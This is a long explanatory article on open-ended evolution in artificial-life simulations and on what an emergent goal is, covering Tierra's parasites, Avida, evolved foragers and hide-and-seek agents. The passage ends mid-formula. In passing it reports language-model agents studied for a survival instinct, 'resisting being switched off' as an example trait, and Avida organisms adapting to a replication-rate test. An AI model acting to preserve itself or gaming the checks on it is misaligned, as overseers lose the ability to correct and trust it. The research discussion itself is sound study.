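# Open-ended evolution in populations of AI agents, and what it shows about emergent goals

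## What is being evolved, and what would count as an emergent goal?

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new forms without settling into a fixed state or a cycle (some definitions also require the forms to grow more complex). Life on Earth is the usual example. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living processes by building them in software, robots or chemistry, have tried to reproduce open-ended evolution on computers for about as long as computers have existed. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) traces the effort to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s worked on the logic of machines that build copies of themselves and pass on their mutations.

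The individuals in such a world are agents, which are programs that sense part of their surroundings and act on them. An agent may be a short piece of machine code or a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. In some recent experiments it is a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, which reads a description of its situation and writes down what it does next. Agents gather resources, interfere with one another, reproduce and die. Nobody scripts their behaviour in detail, yet after enough generations they can look as if they want things. An emergent goal is, loosely, a goal that arises without anyone programming it. Whether an experiment has produced one depends on what evolved and on which of several meanings of "goal" the researcher uses.

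### Three conditions and a thirsty forager

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour (variation). Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, the expected number of descendants a variant leaves relative to others in its population (heredity). The population evolves while all three principles hold.

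These principles don't require genes or scarcity. Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would work as well as Mendelian inheritance, and by the same reasoning, copied code, weights or prompts would work too. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world that meets all three conditions. Its largest maps have over a million grid cells, and its populations exceed 60,000 foragers, each of which needs water, energy and biomass. A small network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights controls each forager's behaviour. When a forager reproduces, the program copies those weights into the child (heredity) and adds a little random noise to them (variation). Reproduction is differential because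 the "reproduce" action works only for a forager that has gathered enough resources to give some away. Every action uses up water and energy, and a forager that uses too much soon dies.

Early in one run, an observer could easily have mistaken a lucky starting position for an evolved ability to seek resources. After 5,000 time steps, every forager that started on dry land had died for lack of water, while those that started in the water had multiplied. This was differential reproduction on a large scale, but the starting weights were random, and Bejjani and colleagues remark that the population did not yet contain policies that could seek out resources efficiently. The survivors had started in the right place, and their offspring inherited that advantage because each child appears in the cell behind its parent.

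A population can also meet the conditions for natural selection without changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry describes a case, due to Samir Okasha, in which parents with some trait have more offspring on average and offspring resemble their parents on average, but the population stays the same because the prolific parents' offspring don't resemble them. Okasha's remedy is to check whether the parents with many offspring have offspring that carry the trait. In a simulation that logs every birth, a researcher can count those offspring directly.

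### Who decides which agents reproduce

An explicit fitness function is a score, written by the experimenter, that decides which agents the program copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selection by such a score to horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses. An experimenter who wants a walking robot measures how far each robot gets before it falls, and copies the controllers that got farthest. Under implicit selection there is no score. Agents compete for food, processor time or memory, and those that gather enough survive to reproduce, as in the forager world.

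Researchers who hope for open-ended evolution have often preferred implicit selection. In 1991, Thomas Ray released self-copying programs into a block of computer memory called *Tierra*. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he objected to worlds with built-in scores because "the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions". A world with implicit selection still depends on its designer's choices. The designer decided that walking uses up water and that producing a child uses up biomass, and changing how much each one uses would favour different foragers.

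Many worlds mix the two arrangements. Polyworld, where agents with evolved neural networks eat, fight and mate, has no fitness function as long as the population sustains itself. According to *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011), it uses a rough score to pick parents for replacements when numbers fall too low, and to pick which agent dies when two others mate at the population ceiling. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty language-model agents that answered arithmetic problems for simulated money. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. Pilgrim and colleagues describe this selection as a product of the market, with no specified fitness function. That description fits the bankruptcies, but the program also used profit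 as a score when it drew each new agent's parent from the five most profitable survivors.

Even an explicit score is rarely the only selection pressure. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) reviews work on robot populations that exchange genetic material when they meet. It points out that these robots can evolve to maximise their encounters with other robots, whatever task the experimenter set, because encounters spread their genomes.

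### Evolution across generations, learning within a life

In the forager world, a forager's weights don't change during its life, so its policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action, stays fixed too. Only evolution changes the policies in the population.

Reinforcement learning changes a single agent during its life, so its policy can improve without any agent dying. As the agent acts, it receives a stream of numbers, the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the long run. If drinking gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the agent gradually comes to favour the steps that lead to a drink, including early steps that give no reward themselves.

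A reward function determines which situations are rewarded and how much. In AI research an engineer usually writes it. For animals, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, researchers ultimately credit evolution. A simulation can also run learning inside evolution. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes one in which each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, must learn during its life how to collect as much of that reward as it can, and passes a mutated version of the function to its children before dying of hunger or old age.

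### Three senses of "goal"

In the loosest sense, a goal is a pattern that an observer reads into behaviour. Under what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer describes a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps predict what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version, in which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves well. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze with no cheese, this measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. And when the mouse does reach the cheese, its behaviour may fit several goals at once, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not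 an objective measure, only a measure of how well a chosen model fits the system. Even if that goes too far, attributing a goal in this sense always involves choosing a description.

A goal can also be an inherited reward that steers learning. This kind of goal is inside the agent and can differ from fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put a learner in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They then tried 3,240 reward functions, an exhaustive search standing in for evolution, to see which gave the fittest learners. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty more heavily than being hungry alone, and every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also punished thirst. Drinking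 is a sub-goal with respect to fitness, since it helps only by letting the agent eat, but relief from thirst is part of the learner's reward itself.

In the remaining sense, which applies only to agents that use language, a goal is an aim the agent states in words. In the simulation behind *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), each language-model agent spends energy to move or reproduce, and at every step writes out its current thoughts and goals before acting. These statements are evidence that no other kind of agent provides, but they are output from the same network that picks the actions, and they can disagree with those actions.

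Suppose three foragers walk south to a lake. The first does so by reflex, because its ancestors that turned south when dry left more descendants. The second has learned the way and goes because it finds drinking rewarding. The third is a language model that writes "I need water, I want to live" and sets off. Their tracks are identical, and an observer could describe all three as seeking water.

If we drain the lake and fill one to the north, the reflex forager walks south and dies, and only its distant descendants, if it has any, will turn north. The reward-driven forager also starts south out of habit, finds no reward, wanders, and with luck learns the new route before it dies of thirst. The language model may read that there is water to the north and go there at once. Or it may repeat that it wants to live and walk south anyway, in which case its statement was a poor guide to what drove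 its behavior. If we then give the reward-driven forager a liquid that triggers the reward but does not hydrate, it will drink until it dies, because it was pursuing the reward, which happened to keep its ancestors alive in their world.

### Four tests of the evidence

A trait that becomes common in a population of agents, such as walking to water, hoarding, or resisting being switched off, did not necessarily spread by selection. Even if agents with the trait reproduce at a different rate, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the trait may not have caused the difference. The researcher has to show that carriers leave more copies because of the trait, ideally by adding or removing it and counting again. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a lineage that the experimenters selected for skill at catching blocks, in which the score rose from 0.475 to 0.96 in 72 steps.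 A mutation that doubled the computation needed to make a copy also got through because the score didn't count computation, though a later observer might have wrongly assumed that the mutation served a purpose.

A neutral control tests whether drift or mutation bias could explain a result, by repeating the run with the same copying and mutation but random survival. Drift is change through luck in who gets copied. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the standard result that a variant with no advantage that holds *k* of *M* places will eventually take over the whole population with probability *k*/*M*. A single agent among twenty thus has a 5 per cent chance of becoming everyone's ancestor by luck alone. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs, which removed two random agents per round, an average of only 6.7 founding lineages were left after 25 rounds.

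Mutation bias is the tendency of a copying process to produce some changes more often than others, and it matters most when a language model writes the mutations. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. In 87 per cent of these chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. A conventional random mutation operator showed no comparable convergence. A population can therefore settle on one design because the mutating model keeps writing it. In the arithmetic market, agents' outputs grew longer both with and without selection for accuracy. Their average length rose from 312 to 443 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) where the market rewarded accuracy, and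 from 310 to 383 in the neutral runs. Without the neutral runs as a control, the first increase would look like selection for longer working. The final difference in length was not statistically significant, and Pilgrim and colleagues attribute their other three main changes to selection, but not this one.

One test of whether an agent has a goal is whether it still pursues the outcome when the usual route is blocked. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) names two signature features of goal-directed systems: persistence, which is returning to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity, which is finding that path from many starting points. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of the dung beetle, which leaves a crowded dung pile and keeps finding its way outward even when an obstacle forces it briefly back towards the pile. The drained lake was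 a test of this kind. Agents can pass it to different degrees, and passing does not prove that an agent represents water internally, because evolution can also produce a reflex for getting around walls. Failing is more informative, because a forager that pushes against a fence within sight of the lake has a habit, and calling the lake its goal explains little more.

It also matters whether the trait was present at the start. Bejjani and colleagues' foragers began with random weights, so any skill must have come later. A language model, however, has already learned from human writing, in which people and animals go to great lengths to stay alive. The prompt in the survival-instinct experiment left out any survival objective, but the model may already have had one. Researchers can check for this by measuring the first generation as carefully as the last. If the founders already avoid danger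 as much as their descendants do, selection in that world did not create the trait, though it may have maintained it. A neutral run, which has no selection, would test this, because a trait that selection had been maintaining should begin to decay.

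## What has evolved in worlds that set no objective?

Thomas Ray wrote a single program for *Tierra*, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself, and put one copy into an empty block of computer memory. Within a few million executed instructions, the memory typically also held programs Ray had not written, which could not copy themselves but reproduced by running their neighbours' code.

### Tierra's parasites

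In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray called the block of memory the soup. It had room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program had its own stretch of memory, and other programs could read and run the code there but could not overwrite it. Each program also had its own simulated processor, and the system gave every processor a short turn in rotation, so programs competed for processor time as well as memory.

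When programs filled 80 per cent of the soup, a routine called the reaper began deleting them from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and a program that made an error moved up a place, so old and faulty programs tended to be deleted first. The system mutated programs by flipping random bits, about one somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

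To reproduce, the first program found its beginning and end by searching for short marker patterns. It subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a free block of that length, and called a copying procedure, which had its own marker. The procedure copied the program into the block one instruction at a time, and the copy then received a processor.

A single flipped bit in instruction 42 can produce a parasite by turning the marker for the copying procedure into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which leaves its child without the copying procedure. The child still has the instruction that calls this procedure, and the system's search for the marker continues past the child's own boundary. If a full-length program lies within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions), the child's processor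 runs that neighbour's copying code and produces another 45-instruction program. The parasite does not directly harm its host. Ray (1991) noted in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that the host loses only because the parasite competes better.

The parasite makes the same call that its parent used to find its own copying procedure. Nothing in the parasite's code refers to hosts, though an observer could easily describe it as looking for one.

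Ray checked some of these relationships by growing chosen programs together, which is close to the ideal test of adding a trait and counting the copies. The 45-instruction parasite and the original program coexisted in a stable cycle. When grown with a 79-instruction program that had evolved later, the same parasite reproduced a little and then vanished, so the newer program was resistant. One 51-instruction parasite could live alongside the resistant program, but fourteen others of that length could not.

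Some full-length programs later evolved a copying procedure that did not return control to the parasite that called it. The parasite's processor then loaded the host's location and size, and from then on it copied the host. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction. Shorter programs then appeared that could reproduce only in clusters, because each relied on a neighbour to pass its processor to the right place. 27-instruction "cheaters" settled between them and captured the processor on its way. Ray's social terms, such as "cheater", describe where a processor jumps next.

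Selection also improved the copying itself. In one long run, a descendant's copying loop repeated its working steps three times per pass, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Programmers call this loop unrolling. Faster copying is about the most direct route to fitness in this world, and selection favored it without a score. Whether such a world keeps producing novelties is a separate question, with its own measures.

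### Avida, where logic pays

Avida also starts from a hand-written program that can copy itself, but it rewards programs for solving logic problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability can arise through small random changes. Each population lived on a grid with 3,600 places, and each new program replaced any program already in the place where it landed. A program received energy, meaning the right to execute instructions, in proportion to its length. It could get more by reading 32-bit strings and writing the correct answer to one of nine logic problems. Solving the simplest problems doubled its energy supply, while solving the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever their bits match.

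Avida is partly scored. The experimenters don't use a score to pick the parents, but they chose nine abilities and set a reward for each. Any check on reproduction also becomes part of the environment. In other work, Avida organisms adapted to a test of their replication rate.

The founding program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. It could solve none of the nine problems. The only logic instruction in its language was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, coordinated with other instructions, and the shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions.

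They ran 50 populations for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 generations, and 23 evolved EQU. They then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler problems, testing 36 different combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, so no particular simpler problem was essential. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent fell just short of statistical significance. But when they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tried more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

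The evidence that selection spread EQU is unusually good, because Lenski and colleagues could rerun any ancestor and undo any mutation. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful without the EQU reward. They also traced one winning lineage, in which EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a genome of 60 instructions, 35 of which it needed. The mutation just before had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried that damaged genome. When the researchers reversed the damaging mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU.

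With hindsight, the simpler problems look like sub-goals on the way to EQU, but no program solved them in order to reach it. Solving each one gave programs an immediate advantage, and where it gave none, selection did not preserve the ability.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's group both began with a program that already worked, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. In every round they paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in half again. They never scored programs, added new ones or removed any. Their language, an extension of a minimal one called Brainfuck, has instructions that copy a byte from one position to another, so either half of a pair can overwrite the other. Only 10 of the 256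 possible byte values are instructions.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Replicators were rarely present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent when the researchers planted one hand-written replicator. Switching off random mutation made little difference to the share of runs with takeovers, and when the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings, the share rose to about half. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, and that lucky starting strings and random mutation played a smaller part.

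Later work from the same Google team changes that explanation. The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only once it had spread, because they measured how compressible the whole soup had become. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, instead tested individual programs by running each one repeatedly against random strings and checking whether its copies still worked. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million tested programs. Drawing uniformly random strings took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. This suggests that interaction between programs is how replicators spread, but not an especially good way to find them. When Knierim and colleagues stopped the soup from assembling copied pieces into larger ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

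Whether replicators emerge also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. No replicator arose from random code in either language in billions of executions. Replicators planted in the soup often took over in both languages, so the obstacle was getting the first one to arise.

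Before a replicator appears, almost nothing in the soup passes on its features reliably, so selection has little effect. Once one appears, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold, and selection occurs without anyone introducing it. On a grid of programs written for the Z80, a real microprocessor, early replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method. Later replicators used the chip's built-in instruction for copying blocks of memory and usually displaced the early ones.

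### Neural networks in an ecology

In worlds where a neural network controls a simulated body, reproduction is usually a built-in action, and evolution produces the behaviour that gets an agent the resources it needs to reproduce.

Polyworld, described in Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, is an early example. Each agent sees an image of the world from its own position. Genes set the layout of its neural network, and Hebbian learning changes the strengths of the connections during its life, adjusting each one according to the joint activity of the neurons it links. A dead agent turns into food, so agents can get food by killing. The behavior that evolved was not always clever. One early species, the frenetic joggers, ran straight ahead at full speed, constantly trying to eat and mate. Its world was undemanding,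 and it bumped into enough food and partners to survive.

Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, later used Polyworld to test whether selection makes brains more complex, with one of the few proper neutral controls in this literature. Their measure of complexity is high when the parts of a network share information but also specialise. They ran ten worlds normally, with the old rough fitness score switched off, and logged every birth and death. Then they ran each world again "in lockstep". For each birth in the original run, the program created an agent from two random parents, and for each death it killed a random agent. Both runs had the same population history and the same kinds of mutation, but in the second an agent's behaviour had no effect on whether it survived or reproduced.

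For roughly the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster under selection, because the founders could not sustain their numbers and better brains helped. Once the population reached a good enough solution, selection began to hold complexity steady. The drifting populations, in which parents and deaths were random, caught up at around step 7,000 and stayed more complex on average until the end, at step 30,000. Since drift produced the larger rise, an increase in complexity between the start and end of a normal run does not show that selection caused all of it.

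Yaeger and colleagues also tried using complexity as an explicit fitness function. Complexity rose to about three times its level in the normal runs, and the agents spun in place.

Two more recent projects moved closer to large populations that evolve freely. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) let population size vary and generations overlap in one continuous world. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gave up to 256 agents machines they could program, and reported rudimentary communication, agriculture and tool use.

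### An ecological game

Bejjani and colleagues, whose foragers need water, energy and biomass, formally defined this kind of world. They started from the stochastic game, a standard model of several agents learning in a shared environment. It has sets of agents *I*, states *S* and actions *A*, a starting distribution over states, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. They removed the reward function and added a population function, Γ(*s*), which gives the living agents in state *s* and their parents, to make an "ecological game". An observation function *O*(*s*, *i*) limits what agent *i* can sense.

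Removing the reward leaves the definition with no quantity for an agent to maximise. The population function records births and deaths, but agents receive no reward for either.

Water that a forager spends returns to the landscape and flows downhill. Energy disappears when used and slowly grows again on uneaten biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, and a forager that dies drops everything it was carrying where it died. All foragers sense their own age, health and supplies, and the resources in their cell. Some also have a compass, which gives one of four headings, and some can see the 7 × 7 patch of cells around them. They can rest, turn, step forward, eat, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack. The noise that mutates a child's weights has a standard deviation of 0.03.

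#### Trips inland

The first experiments took place on a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. In one run without a compass, foragers that strayed onto the land often failed to find their way back and died there. Each of these deaths moved biomass out of the sea, and by step 50,000 the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled. The sea could no longer feed the population, and the last forager died around step 185,000.

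In a run with a compass, the population shrank in the same way at first. Then, at around step 150,000, some foragers began to walk inland, eat and walk back to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted until the run ended at 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and they counted it as present if uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran four random seeds (separate runs with different random numbers) for each size of world, with these results:

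| Grid | Founders | Mining with compass | Average fall in land biomass where mining occurred with compass | Mining without compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 14% | 1 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 20% | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 45% | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 58% | 0 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 82% | 0 of 4 |

Mining evolved in all four seeds at 256 × 256 and above when agents had a compass. That is a small sample, and in 16 further seeds at 256 × 256, one population with a compass failed to evolve mining. The largest worlds also passed the 10 per cent threshold by the smallest margin, presumably because much of a very large beach is too far inland for a forager to reach and return from.

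On an island map, 3 of 4 populations without a compass also took up mining, although they removed far less of the biomass than populations with one (39 per cent against 95). Any straight line across an island ends in water, and a forager can walk straight without sensing which way it faces.

Bejjani and colleagues' main text contradicts itself on whether small or large worlds discover mining sooner. In their statistical analysis of 192 runs, a 512 × 512 world that had not yet discovered mining was about six times as likely to do so at any given moment as a 128 × 128 world (hazard ratio 6.07, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.61 to 10.20). Having a compass multiplied the rate of discovery by about 35. But among the four-seed compass runs that discovered mining, it began at an average of 58,000 steps at both sizes. Extinction seems to have been the main obstacle in small worlds, where it happened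 at about 25 times the rate in larger ones.

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world does better only because it amounts to many small worlds running side by side. They compared 4 compass runs at 512 × 512 with 64 runs at 128 × 128, which have the same total area and the same number of founders. Agents discovered mining in all four large worlds, and none of those worlds died out, while many of the small ones collapsed. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that more mutations arise in a large connected population and that a locally successful variant takes longer to spread across it, so other variants survive longer.

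#### Foragers that can see

Bejjani and colleagues compared sighted and blind populations on an ocean map where foragers could attack. On the 512 × 512 map, sighted foragers spent 26 per cent of their actions moving and 53 per cent eating, while blind foragers spent 42 per cent moving and 40 per cent eating. The same ocean supported more than twice as many sighted foragers as blind ones. On the largest map, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 and blind ones about 23,000, although the sighted runs stopped at 1.7 million steps for lack of computing time.

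Sighted foragers at 512 × 512 also attacked about a third as often as blind ones, and killed about 0.75 foragers per attack against 0.38. One attack kills everything in a 3 × 3 square and can kill several foragers, so 0.75 kills per attack doesn't mean that 75 per cent of attacks succeeded. At 128 × 128, blind foragers killed more per attack (0.85 against 0.78). Bejjani and colleagues observed that blind foragers sometimes crowd together, which would give even an unaimed attack plenty of victims. The advantage of sight in attacking is clear only on the two largest maps. Kills per attack also doesn't measure whether the killer ate what its victim dropped, so calling this behaviour "predation" slightly overstates the evidence.

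Another experiment gives better evidence about why foragers attack. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage an attack did, kills per attack fell, as they would under any policy, but the foragers also evolved to attack less often. Weakening attacks does not by itself make agents attack less, so the lower attack rate suggests selection for attacking when it benefits the attacker.

#### How much of this is selection?

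On the 256 × 256 beach, mining evolved in at least three of four seeds across roughly a tenfold range of mutation strengths, and populations well outside that range tended to die out. Removing the compass or the eyes shows which senses mining depends on.

None of these comparisons removes selection. A lockstep run like Polyworld's would, and it should be feasible because the simulator already tracks births and parents. Randomly chosen parents would be very unlikely to produce foragers that commute between land and sea, so the case for selection there is strong even without this control. The case is weaker for details such as the exact attack rate, which could easily drift. Ray's method would also help. A researcher could release miners and non-miners onto the same beach and count their descendants.

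### What "goal" can mean without memory

These foragers have no memory. At each step, the network uses only the current sensor readings to set a probability for each action, and the same readings always give the same probabilities. A miner can't recall where it left the water or how far it has walked. It also doesn't learn during its life, unlike an agent with an evolved reward function.

Yet the agent makes a round trip without any memory. It would be enough for it to follow two rules, walking toward the sea when water runs low and walking inland when water is plentiful and biomass is short. It is unknown whether the evolved networks work this way, but the example shows how such an agent can behave differently on the way out and on the way back. It senses the supplies it is carrying, which partly substitute for memory.

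Such a forager would pass part of Lee and McShea's test for goal-directedness, by showing modest persistence and plasticity. If another forager blocked its path and it ended up facing the wrong way, its compass reading would change but its thirst would not, and the same rule would turn it back towards the sea. The rule would also work from anywhere on the beach. An observer who assumed the forager was trying to get back to the water would predict its next fifty steps well.

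The prediction would be wrong on a beach with the sea on the opposite side, where the forager would fail as the reflex forager did at the drained lake. "It heads west when dry" would then have been the better description all along. Results from other maps suggest the same limit. No single direction leads back to water from everywhere around a lake or along a channel, and compass populations took up mining in only 2 of 4 seeds on the lake map and 3 of 4 on the channel map. These results are only suggestive, because Bejjani and colleagues tested each population on the map where it had evolved.

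The population is more flexible than any of its members. On one island, foragers mined parts of the shore until the trips became so difficult that they died before getting back to water. Their deaths built up a new wall of biomass on the land, and the population later evolved to mine that as well. The population's behavior changed because foragers with different weights survived, not because any individual changed its policy. To an observer, though, the population might seem to have given up on a food source and returned to it when conditions improved.

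Reaching water is a sub-goal for these foragers only in the sense that it was for the reflex forager. It helped their ancestors, but the foragers need not represent it internally. Fitness is even less accessible to them, because no sensor counts a forager's descendants. A forager's policy can respond to thirst, biomass, age and heading, but not to how many copies of itself it leaves.

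## Do evolving populations keep producing new strategies?

When foragers died on the island's shore, their bodies formed a wall of biomass that changed the problem their descendants faced. Competitors change each other's problems more directly. If foxes get faster, slow rabbits die young, and once most rabbits are fast, slow foxes go hungry. This is coevolution, in which each population or lineage is part of the environment that selects the others. It looks like a natural route to open-ended evolution, because each side's solutions create new problems for the other.

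### Two creatures and a cube

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures built from jointed blocks, along with the neural circuits that moved them, in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. If they finished at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the cube, the first creature's fitness was

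*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube while its opponent finished 3 units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore gain either by reaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it.

In most runs two species evolved side by side, and each creature fought the best member of the other species from the previous generation. Some species evolved to fall on the cube, and others crawled or rolled to it. When both species could reach it, some began to shove the opponent away or cover the cube with their bodies. One of the most successful creatures swatted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. The lead switched between the species many times in some runs, but in others one species stayed ahead throughout, so competition alone did not guarantee an arms race.

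Most of these creatures went through the same motions whatever the opponent did. A few used light sensors to follow the cube when it moved. If having a goal means still pursuing an outcome when something blocks the usual route, these few come closer to having the cube as a goal. Sims suspected that more creatures would become adaptable if each had to face many species, since a fixed routine can be enough against one or two.

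The scores could not show whether the creatures were improving, because the two scores in a contest always average 1. Two clumsy species therefore have the same average fitness as two skilled ones. To get around this, Sims collected the best creatures from separate runs and had them compete against each other.

### Winning every time and going in a circle

A population can keep producing new winners without producing new strategies. Suppose every agent plays rock. A mutant that plays paper beats all of them, leaves more offspring and takes over. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, which returns the population to where it began. After three hundred such takeovers, each by a strategy that beats the one before it, the population has still used only three strategies.

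Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case of frequency dependence, in which a strategy's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Rock is the fittest strategy in a population of scissors and the least fit in a population of paper.

The usual remedy is to keep the old champions and test each newcomer against all of them. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a tie half a point. After rock and paper have each been champion once, scissors scores 1 point against the pair, while another paper scores 1.5, so paper stays on top. Scissors overtakes it only after paper has been champion three times, and later turns of the cycle take even longer. With three moves the cycle never stops, because no move beats both of the others. In a richer game, some strategy may beat all the old champions, and testing against the whole history favours it in a way that testing against only the latest champion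 does not.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known arms race between learning agents at the AI company OpenAI. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers competed in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

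At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to move a ramp to the shelter and climb in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built anything.

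Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there, but after a total of 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter. A quirk in the simulation made this possible by letting an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was gripping. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

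No agent received a reward for touching a box or a ramp. Locking a ramp was a sub-goal, since it helped earn the team's reward only by keeping the hiders out of sight later. The reward stayed the same throughout, and the new problems came from the opponents.

The agents in this experiment learned through reinforcement learning, not evolution. They shared one set of network weights, which the learning algorithm adjusted after batches of play. No agent reproduced or died, so there was no selection among a population. The experiment shows that competition can produce a sequence of strategies under ordinary training, in this case with six stages, but it gives no reason to expect that dozens more would follow.

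### Digital Red Queen

Evolutionary biologists use the name "Red Queen" for the idea that a species must keep adapting just to hold its place among others that are adapting too. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI built an algorithm around this idea in *Digital Red Queen* (January 2026). It uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984.

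In Core War, programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The machine runs the warriors' instructions in turn. Unlike the programs in *Tierra*, a warrior can overwrite its neighbours' code. If a warrior's process (its current place in the code) reaches an instruction called DAT, that process ends, so some warriors scatter DATs through the memory. Others copy themselves to many places, or search for an opponent before attacking. A warrior can start extra processes, and it survives as long as any of its processes is running.

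The algorithm starts with one warrior, *w*₀. In round *t* it looks for a new warrior that does as well as possible against all the earlier ones:

*w*ₜ = argmax over *w* of E[ Fitness(*w*; {*w*₀, *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁}) ]

"Argmax" means the warrior that makes the quantity after it largest, and E is an average over battles with different random starting positions. The old warriors never change. In practice, the search finds a good warrior, but not necessarily the best one.

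For a battle with *N* warriors lasting 𝒯 steps, the fitness of warrior *i* is

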